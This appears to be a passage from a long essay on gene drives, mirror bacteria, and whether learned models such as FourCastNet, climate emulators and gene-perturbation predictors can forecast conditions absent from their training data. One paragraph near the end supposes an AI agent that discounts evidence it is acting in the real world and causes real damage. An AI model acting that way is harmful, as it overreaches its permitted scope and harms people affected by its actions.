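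Self-limiting designs die out on their own, without needing a barrier to stop them. A daisy-chain drive has several parts, each of which helps the next to spread, but nothing helps the first part. If carriers of the first part have 10 per cent fewer offspring, its frequency in the population halves about every seven generations. Once the first part is gone, nothing helps the second, so it declines too. The benefit also fades, so releases must be repeated. A mutation that joined the parts together could also turn the design into a self-propagating drive.

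Even a limit that works may apply only to the engineered gene. From 2013, in Jacobina, Brazil, the British company Oxitec released mosquitoes carrying a gene that kills nearly all their offspring. In 2019 researchers found that a few offspring had survived and passed other genes from the laboratory strain to local mosquitoes. Critics rejected the suggestion that this had made the local mosquitoes hardier, and the journal published a note of concern about the researchers' paper. The finding still shows that a strain's other genes can spread even when the engineered gene is limited.

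People have proposed releasing a second gene drive to overwrite the first in an emergency. Models by Michael Vella and colleagues suggested in 2017 that the two could persist together, with their numbers rising and falling. The second drive would also be an untested release, so it would be unwise to count on it to stop the first.

### Malaria and the decision to release

The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance recommends testing modified mosquitoes first in laboratories and cages, then in small releases in confined or isolated places, and then in larger trials that measure disease. It also recommends continued monitoring after approval. NewsGhana's *Inside the science* describes the early stages at Target Malaria, a research group that includes the Imperial College team. Scientists there also compare how long modified mosquitoes live, how they bite and whether they carry disease. *Post-release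 monitoring pathway for the deployment of gene drive-modified mosquitoes* draws on experience with biological control to plan what should follow a release.

Staging works well for sterile insects and self-limiting genes, because the team can stop the releases and wait for the gene to disappear. A self-propagating drive could spread beyond the test site during the second stage, which would make that stage the final release. Testing on an isolated island offers some protection, but only if very few mosquitoes leave it.

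UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves* reported in November 2026 that nobody had released gene-drive mosquitoes in the wild. Target Malaria hopes to begin field trials in an African country by 2030. In Uganda, it is studying a modified strain that produces more males but has no drive. Burkina Faso suspended the group's work in August 2025 and later ended it, citing biosafety, limited results and scientific sovereignty. Ali Tapsoba, who represents a coalition there that monitors biotechnology, wants a moratorium because of possible ecological effects.

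Attempts at an international ban have so far failed. In 2018, the parties to the United Nations biodiversity convention declined to impose a moratorium and instead asked for case-by-case assessments and the consent of affected communities. In October 2025, members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature narrowly rejected a moratorium on releasing modified wild species.

According to UA.News, malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024, most of them in Africa. That is almost 1,700 a day. Suppose a drive had a 30 per cent chance of working and would prevent a tenth of these deaths. A two-year delay would then lead to about 37,000 more deaths on average. Opponents of release have no comparable figure for the ecological risk, but some delays can be justified without one. As with the dam, the value of waiting depends on what people learn. A two-year delay might be justified if researchers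 used it for experiments with resistance or migration, but not if nobody studied anything.

The worst direct effect of a suppression drive is also easier to bound than the effects of a toad. If the drive stays within a few related mosquito species, its worst direct effect is to remove those species. A 2019 review by Catherine Collins and colleagues found no predator known to rely on *Anopheles gambiae*, and other insects would probably replace it as food. The bound holds only if nothing important depends on the mosquitoes and the drive cannot enter more distant species. The evidence for the first condition comes from limited fieldwork.

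The bound does not cover the effects on people if the drive succeeds and then fails. Repeated infections give adults in places with a lot of malaria some immunity. If a drive suppressed the disease for ten years before resistance to the drive spread, malaria would return to a population with less immunity. Health services could reduce this danger by keeping bednets and medicines available, but governments would be tempted to cut health budgets after a long success.

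The drive would also cross borders, whether or not neighbouring countries had agreed to it. Ifedayo Adetifa, a former head of Nigeria's disease-control agency, argues that African countries should own the data and make the final decision, and has asked who would pay for any harm and whether anyone could stop a release. At present, probably nobody could stop a self-propagating drive. At a meeting described in APMEN's *Exploring the Future of Vector Control*, Jackson Champer, who designs such drives, listed resistance, effects on other species and the lack of field tests among the open questions. I think the number of deaths justifies urgent work towards a trial, and that the first trial should use a design that can die out.

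### Mirror bacteria

Gene drives at least act through species that biologists know, whereas mirror bacteria, which nobody has made, would be new to every ecosystem on Earth. Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms.

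According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, scientists raised the danger of mirror life in 1992, but it attracted little attention until December 2024. Katarzyna Adamala and 37 co-authors then published a warning in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. Several of them had seen making such organisms as a long-term goal but changed their minds because of their own analysis, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless there is compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

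Immune systems detect bacteria, and enzymes break them down, by binding to molecules of a particular shape. Many of these defences would bind poorly or not at all to a mirror bacterium, whose molecules are mirror images of the usual ones. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not use its machinery to reproduce, and many predators and antibiotics would probably fail to kill it too. It might therefore grow inside people, animals and plants without provoking the usual immune response, and persist in soil and water.

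The bacterium would also be at a disadvantage because it could not use many of the nutrients that ordinary life produces. But it would not have to grow fast. A population whose cells divide once a week will still grow if fewer than half of them die each week. With few natural enemies, even a poorly fed bacterium could leave more than one successor on average. University of Hull scientists warn that it might then displace native species and disrupt food webs. Taleb's group would consider this a clear case of possible ruin.

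Critics and supporters disagree about how much harm a mirror bacterium could do. kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language article from October 2026, notes that British scientific advisers saw uncertainty in both directions. The reversed molecules that hide the bacterium from the immune system might also prevent it from attaching to ordinary cells and infecting them. This is a serious objection to predictions of a pandemic, but a weaker one to the fear that the bacterium would multiply in the environment or in a wound. The claim that it would end all life goes well beyond the evidence, since nobody has observed such an organism.

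Estimates of the time left before someone could make a mirror bacterium also differ. The Science group estimated at least a decade. The Sainsbury Laboratory's *TSL Scientists Advise on Plant Risks of "Mirror Bacteria"*, a statement from the institute of two of the co-authors, says it is likely decades away. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years and quotes another co-author, Jack Szostak, as saying that the timing depends on how many of the steps prove difficult.

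A more practical dispute is over where research should stop. Single mirror molecules cannot reproduce, and some may make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A ban on the whole field could end useful work on drugs and materials. In January 2025 Britain's chief scientific adviser chaired a meeting of experts on the subject. The notes, published by the Government Office for Science (2025), call for a clear distinction between mirror molecules and anything that can copy itself. They are not government policy, and they do not settle the hard cases, where harmless research might make a living mirror cell easier to build.

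Official concern has grown since then. kz24.news reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in 2026 that the consequences of mirror life could be catastrophic. It also reports that in July the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to stop anyone, anywhere, from creating it. An international conference in Singapore discussed the problem in September. The Straits Times describes proposals to screen orders for synthetic DNA and limit work aimed at making mirror organisms, while still allowing useful mirror molecules.

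The case for restraint is stronger for mirror bacteria than for gene drives, even though the danger is more speculative. People may die every day that a gene drive is withheld, but delaying mirror bacteria would sacrifice little, because most of the known benefits of mirror biology come from molecules that cannot reproduce. Delay also gives scientists time to test how immune systems respond to isolated mirror molecules, which they can do without making a living cell. These tests could raise or lower estimates of the danger, but scientists would still have to predict how a whole mirror bacterium would behave in a forest or a lung.

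## Whether learned models recognise conditions outside their data

Nobody has observed a mirror bacterium growing in a forest, so any forecast of what one would do there goes beyond the evidence. The same is true whenever a learned model predicts the effects of an action nobody has tried. A safe region drawn from such a model is trustworthy only if the model is accurate about untried actions or its stated uncertainty widens where it is wrong. A planner can avoid an action if the model puts its chance of harm anywhere from 0 to 50 per cent, but a wrong prediction with a narrow range can put harmful actions inside the safe region.

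Ordinary tests seldom reveal this problem because their conditions resemble the training data. Researchers learn more by leaving some conditions out of the training data and then testing the model on them. The clearest example comes from weather forecasting.

### Hiding the strongest storms

FourCastNet is a weather model trained on records of past weather instead of built to solve the equations of physics. It takes the state of the atmosphere, predicts the state six hours later, and repeats from there. For *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained it on data from 1979 to 2015 after removing every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure, so this removed nearly all storms of Category 3 to 5, the top three grades of hurricane.

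The cut also removed a quarter of the data. To check whether having less data was the problem, the researchers trained another version after deleting the same amount at random but keeping every strong storm. They then tested both versions, and one trained on all the data, on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5. Each version made 255 forecasts per storm, because the researchers trained it five times and ran each copy from 51 slightly different starting conditions.

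One of these storms was Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 140 km/h in a single day in 2023. Almost all the forecasts from the two versions trained on strong storms showed Lee's pressure falling below 970 hectopascals, though about a day late. Every forecast from the version trained without them showed the storm weakening at first, and none showed its pressure falling below 980 within five days. The same thing happened across all 20 storms. Even when a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in the training data, this version predicted that it would weaken towards the strengths in that data. A few of its forecasts reached 970, but only because the simulation had become unstable.

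Leaving strong storms out of the training data made almost no difference to the usual scores. All three versions were about equally accurate on global weather and on weaker cyclones, and the version trained without strong storms predicted cyclones' paths about as well as the full one. Anyone choosing between the versions by average accuracy would have had no reason to avoid the one that failed.

The training data still contained examples of low pressure, from deep storms outside the tropics. But these storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour. The two kinds also have different relationships between pressure and wind, so examples of one did not help with the other.

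Training on strong cyclones from a different ocean did help. Sun and colleagues trained two more versions of FourCastNet, one without strong storms from the western Pacific and one without strong storms from the North Atlantic. Each version predicted that every test storm in the ocean with the missing data would intensify, and many of the forecast pressures fell well below 970 hectopascals. The version without strong Pacific storms matched the full version on 3 of 13 storms there. FourCastNet could therefore apply what it had learned about strong storms in one ocean to another, but could not extend what it had learned to storms stronger than those in its training data.

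### Record heat and newer weather models

FourCastNet is an old model by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may extrapolate better. Most studies have tested newer models on record-breaking weather instead of on storms withheld from training. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 papers and describes the largest such test, by Zhang and colleagues. For 2020 alone, that test included 162,751 occasions when a place on land was hotter than at any time in the training period. Three AI models were more accurate than a leading physics-based model on ordinary weather, but less accurate on record heat, cold and wind at nearly every forecast range. The AI models' errors were larger when the weather broke the record by a wider margin.

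*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison was unfair because each AI model gave a single forecast and was trained to predict the average of all possible outcomes. Suppose a place whose record is 40°C is equally likely to reach 38°C or 42°C on a given day. The best forecast of the average is 40°C. If a researcher later looks only at the days that reached 42°C, that forecast will seem 2°C too low every time.

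A fairer test uses ensembles, sets of forecasts meant to cover the range of what might happen. Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles with a physics-based one on heat over land in 2022. Between 39 and 45 per cent of record temperatures were above every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for Google's WeatherNext 2. In forecasts made three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's probabilities also roughly matched how often records happened, while records happened 48 per cent more often than the physics-based ensemble predicted.

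Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, applied a stricter test, counting only temperatures and winds more extreme than any recorded between 1979 and 2021, a period that includes all the models' training years. Four AI ensembles still beat the physics-based one on heat and cold at almost every forecast range and margin beyond the previous record. For heat, their lead grew as the margin increased, partly because the physics-based ensemble predicted too many extreme records. For wind, their lead shrank as margins and forecast ranges increased.

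These results are consistent with the cyclone experiment, because conditions that break a local record may already appear elsewhere in a global model's training data. London had never recorded 40°C before July 2022, but many other cities had. Messori and colleagues describe a similar case in Dubai in 2024, where two AI models forecast extreme rain up to eight days ahead, even though it was about twice the regional maximum in their training data. Sun's group attributes this success to similar storms elsewhere in the data.

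Newer models still have trouble predicting the strength of cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three AI ensembles, including FGN (the research name for WeatherNext 2), on 178 storms. FGN predicted the position of about 90 per cent of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025 better than the physics-based ensemble did. But it underestimated their peak winds, and the spread of its forecasts did not match its errors, even though the same model gave good probabilities for heat on land.

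None of these studies retrained a newer forecasting model without strong storms. The closest is *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), which withheld the most extreme storms when training a program to generate realistic rainstorms. The program still generated many storms as severe as those withheld, which is evidence that learned models can sometimes exceed the extremes they have seen. But this task was easier than the one FourCastNet failed, because the program only had to produce plausible severe storms, not predict which actual storm would become severe.

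### Climate emulators and cooling schemes

Forecasting a storm is different from predicting what would happen if people changed the climate. For the second task, researchers build emulators, which are learned models that imitate a slower, physics-based climate model. An emulator can be no better than the model it imitates, but it can run thousands of scenarios with little computation. Planners would want it to predict the effects of a cooling scheme that nobody has tried.

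Emulators usually learn from standard scenarios of future emissions, in which greenhouse gases and sunlight-reflecting particles from pollution tend to rise and fall together, so their separate effects are hard to tell apart. Suppose every training scenario contains one unit of particles for each unit of gas, and each pair causes 2 degrees of warming. The data fit a gas effect of +3 and a particle effect of −1, but they fit +4 and −2 equally well, and more data from the same scenarios could not show which is right. If somebody then adds two more units of particles to one such pair, the total effect is 3 − 3 = 0 degrees with the first set of values and 4 − 6 = −2 degrees with the second.

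Womack, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) found in *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation* that an emulator trained on six standard scenarios overestimated how much sulphur cools the planet. In a scenario with high emissions and sulphur injection, it predicted the temperature well until the injection began, then predicted too little warming.

They fixed much of the problem by changing the training data. Their program adjusted an artificial history of emissions until an emulator trained on it did well across many kinds of scenario. This emulator reproduced the injection scenario almost perfectly, but the program had used that scenario to design the history. The emulator was also accurate on most of the scenarios that the program had never used, which is better evidence that the fix worked. All these results came from a simple climate model that treats sulphur as ordinary low-altitude pollution,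 so matching the cooling took far more sulphur than a real scheme would use.

Varied data cannot help a model that has no input for the thing people intend to change. *Spatiotemporal Pyramid Flow Matching for Climate Emulation* (2025) introduces a data set of 33,739 simulated years, including simulations of stratospheric spraying. The four inputs commonly used in emulators did not capture the effect of stratospheric particles, so the researchers added a measure of how much sunlight those particles block. Without it, an emulator would receive the same inputs whether or not anybody was spraying, and would have to make the same prediction.

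Two other tests suggest how well emulators work in a climate that merely differs from their training data. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) applied an ocean emulator to conditions of 6,000 years ago. The emulator reproduced the broad climate patterns and the seasons but did poorly on deep-ocean processes. Better standard scores during training did not always bring better results on the ancient climate.

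Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, used the seasons to create a test that needs no new data. They trained up to 200 small networks to predict rainfall in the cooler season and tested them in the warmer one. They also trained networks of the same designs on 1979 to 1988 and tested them on 2019 to 2025. In three of four regions, designs that handled the change of season better also handled the change of climate better. The test is an easy way to reject fragile models, but it is less informative about a cooling scheme, because seasonal data do not include the effects of decades of spraying.

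### Gene changes that nobody has tried

Biologists can get better evidence than climate scientists because they can carry out hundreds of interventions and check each prediction. They switch genes on or off in living cells and measure how this changes the activity of thousands of other genes. Several research groups have trained large models on data from millions of cells, hoping to predict these changes without experiments.

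Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven such models with very simple rules. One comparison used data from an experiment that had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The models learned from the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the remaining pairs.

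The simple rule for pairs added the two single effects on a logarithmic scale. If one change doubles a gene's activity and the other triples it, the rule predicts that both together will increase it sixfold. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this rule, which used no data on pairs.

However, adding effects cannot predict surprises, which a safety planner most needs to know about. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that the effect of a pair of changes differed clearly from the sum of their separate effects in 5,035 cases, about 4 per cent of the 124,000 examined. None of the deep models identified these cases better than a rule that always predicted no change. The models mostly predicted that two changes would partly cancel each other. They rarely predicted reinforcement, and were usually wrong when they did. Reinforcement was also rare in the data, at about 0.6 per cent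 of the measurements, so a model could miss nearly all of it and still have a good average score.

The models did no better at predicting the effects of changing single genes that nobody had changed in the training data. None consistently beat a simple linear model or a rule that always predicted the average result of the earlier changes. The best method was a linear model trained on gene changes in a different type of cell. Training on millions of undisturbed cells helped only slightly, so records of interventions were far more useful here than observations. The same difference between observing and intervening misled the visitor to the cane farms.

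### The dispute over the scores

Supporters of the deep models blame the scoring. *Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) explains how a useless prediction can get a good score. Suppose a change alters 20 genes out of 1,000, each by 2 units. A rule that predicts no change is wrong by 2 on those 20 genes and right on the rest, so its average squared error is 20 × 2² ÷ 1,000 = 0.08. A model that gets all 20 right but is wrong by 0.3 on each of the other 980 has an average squared error of 980 × 0.3² ÷ 1,000, or about 0.088. The model scores worse than the rule, even though only the model predicts the effect.

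Mejia and colleagues scored predictions with more weight on the genes that respond to each change. Predicting the average then scored poorly, as it should, and training one deep model with the weighted score improved it. In October 2025, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* extended the argument to 14 data sets and 13 scores. On the scores it found reliable, deep models beat the average and the linear rules, and sometimes beat the rule that adds two effects.

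Other work has continued to favour simple methods. *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as three well-known models on ten data sets. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports a similar result on four data sets for a related task, predicting how an unseen group of cells will respond to a treatment. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* says that "the jury is still out" and advises choosing scores to suit the intended use.

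A suitable safety score would count the harmful combinations a model misses. Critics of the scoring have made a good case that the deep models learned more than the early comparisons suggested, but they have not shown that the models can find combinations whose effects reinforce each other. Outperforming simple addition "in some cases" is not enough to justify skipping the experiment.

### Planners that reject dangerous actions

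A program can use forecasts as a safeguard by refusing actions based on them. In *Outcome-Aware Agents*, Madapathi (2026) tested such planners on seven artificial systems with 10 or 20 variables. For each of six possible actions, a planner used its learned model to simulate the next three steps. It discarded any action that the simulation showed pushing a chosen variable past a safety limit, and took no action if none was left.

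Madapathi asked whether a causal model would make the planner safer. The causal model learned a separate rule for each variable and a diagram of which variables affect which. When an action set a variable, the model replaced only that variable's rule and used the diagram to trace the effects on other variables. The models it was compared with treated the action as one more input and learned everything together.

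Even a planner that knew the true rules sometimes broke the limit, because chance events also affect the systems. Madapathi therefore measured excess violations with

excess = (v − v_best) ÷ (v_none − v_best)

Here *v* is the planner's rate of unsafe actions, v_best is the rate with the true rules, and v_none is the rate for a planner that expects its actions to have no effect. If v_best were 10 per cent and v_none were 30 per cent, an excess of 0.25 would mean that *v* was 15 per cent.

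| Test | Causal model | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| 10 variables, one changed | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 10 variables, two changed together | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 20 variables, one changed | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 20 variables, two changed together | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The training data contained only changes to one variable at a time, so every paired action was new. The causal model's advantage on pairs in the smaller systems is fairly convincing, since the model was safer than each rival in at least 13 of 15 matched runs. The gap between 0.25 and 0.31 could easily be due to chance, because the causal model was safer in only 8 of 15. The gaps were bigger in the larger systems, but there were only two such systems.

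The benefit vanished when the model had to learn its own hidden variables instead of using the measured ones. Excess violations rose to 0.68 on the smaller systems and 0.90 on the larger, worse than any rival in the test. An action on the third measured variable, for example, changed the model's third hidden variable, but nothing in the training had made the two correspond. A version that kept every possible link in its diagram had excess violations of only 0.20 after Madapathi also gave it, for each situation, the outcome of a different action under the same chance events. A simulator can supply such pairs, but people who intervene in a real river see only the outcome of the action they took.

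An earlier version of the paper claimed a 36-fold reduction in safety violations, a claim Madapathi has since withdrawn. The original causal model learned an empty diagram in every run. The task also did not test indirect effects, since a planner only needed to know that setting a variable changes that variable. The rival's apparent failure to understand causes was a failure to extrapolate, because the dangerous settings lay between 1.6 and 2.5 and its training data stopped at 1.5. When Madapathi moved the danger inside the range of the training data, the rival's rate of unsafe actions fell from 15.6 to 2.0 per cent.

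One author did this work, using synthetic systems whose rules were of the type the causal model assumes. Even so, a causal model given the correct diagram had excess violations of 0.24 and 0.34. Most of its remaining errors came from learning the rules from noisy measurements. An engineer with a perfect diagram of a river basin would still have to estimate how strongly each part affects the others.

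### Language models as forecasters

Language models can predict an intervention's effects in a different way, by drawing on written accounts of past experiments. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects, and did at least as well on experiments whose results were not yet public when its training ended.

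That is an impressive result for a new experiment of a familiar kind. But a correlation measures whether the larger effects got the larger predictions, not whether the predictions were the right size. A model that doubled every effect would still have a correlation of 1, but a planner using a safety limit needs to know the size. Survey experiments also measure how people answer questions soon after reading something, whereas a policy may change what people do for decades.

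In biology, *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines* (Sun, Zhu and Chen, 2026) compared methods based on language models with a program that looks up the most similar known cases and copies their results. The program predicted equally well whether a gene's activity would change, and in which direction. An even simpler rule, which gave each gene its most common answer, was right 62 to 80 per cent of the time on carefully selected data, but its accuracy fell sharply on the full data. A language model's high score on selected data may therefore result from how the data were selected.

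### Whether uncertainty rises when it should

There are two common ways to estimate how far to trust a prediction. The more popular is to build an ensemble and measure how much its members disagree. The members may be separately trained models or runs of one model from slightly different starting conditions.

The usual check on an ensemble is calibration, which means that about 30 per cent of the events it gives a 30 per cent chance should happen. WeatherNext 2 passed this check on record heat, so its uncertainty was useful just beyond local experience. But calibration is an average over tested cases, so an ensemble can be well calibrated over 10,000 ordinary days and still be badly wrong about a type of event that was not among them.

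The ensemble in the FourCastNet experiment combined five separately trained copies of the model with 51 starting conditions, but every copy was trained without strong cyclones. The copies therefore all forecast a moderate storm, and Sun and colleagues note that the model gave no sign its forecast was wrong. More copies trained on the same data would not have helped. This is again the problem of the missing true model, and it also affects SafeOpt, whose warnings depend on a bound on smoothness that cannot be determined from the data.

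The other approach ignores the predictions and measures how far the new conditions are from the training data. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues used a quantity called energy distance:

energy distance = 2 × E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

X and X′ are random draws from the old conditions, Y and Y′ are random draws from the new ones, and E means the average. Suppose the old temperatures were 0 and 2 degrees, equally often, and the new ones are 10 and 12, also equally often. The average gap between an old and a new temperature is 10, and the average gap between two draws from the same group is 1, so the energy distance is 2 × 10 − 1 − 1 = 18. If the two groups were the same, the distance would be 0.

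Stanley-Clamp and colleagues found that the difference between the atmosphere of the 1980s and that of later periods grew clearer over time. A measure like this would detect an unfamiliar climate even if every model in an ensemble agreed. As a safety warning, however, it covers only the quantities somebody chose to measure, so it would have missed the cane toad's poison if the records described only beetles and sugar. It also measures novelty rather than error, and a model may work well in a warmer season or fail after a small change that crosses a threshold. The measure would flag any unprecedented intervention, and the planner would still have to decide whether the novelty was dangerous.

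To prevent harm, a system that recognises unfamiliar conditions must also stop or ask for help. Suppose testers tell an AI agent that it is working in a simulation, but a mistake has connected it to the internet. The agent may find evidence that its surroundings are real, discount it, and do real damage by continuing to act as though it were in a simulation.

### Which kinds of novelty models can handle

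Learned models do best outside their data when a familiar process occurs in an unfamiliar place. Training on strong Atlantic cyclones helped FourCastNet predict strong Pacific ones, and newer models could forecast record heat most likely because they had trained on hot days in other cities. Models can also handle new combinations of factors if the factors act separately, or if the model includes the right causal variables and each one varies independently in its training data. Before relying on a forecast, a planner can often check whether the process has already happened somewhere at the same strength and whether its causes varied independently in past data.

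Models do much worse when a process becomes stronger than in any example in the data, when two causes have always changed together in the data, or when the effect of a combination depends on how its parts interact. Neither the prediction nor the usual measures of uncertainty can reflect a quantity that is missing from the data. Large interventions often involve several of these problems at once. A cooling scheme would keep particles in the stratosphere for longer than any recorded eruption did, and the atmosphere would contain more carbon dioxide than it did during those eruptions. A newly released animal might do most of its damage to species that nobody was counting.

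Planners can at least copy Sun and colleagues' method. Before using a model to approve a dam, they could train it only on the smaller past dams and test whether it predicts the effects of the largest ones. If its predictions are wrong but its uncertainty stays narrow, they should not use it to approve any dam bigger than those in its data. If it passes, they have some reason to trust it for a slightly larger dam on a similar river, but not for the first dam on a river unlike any in the data.
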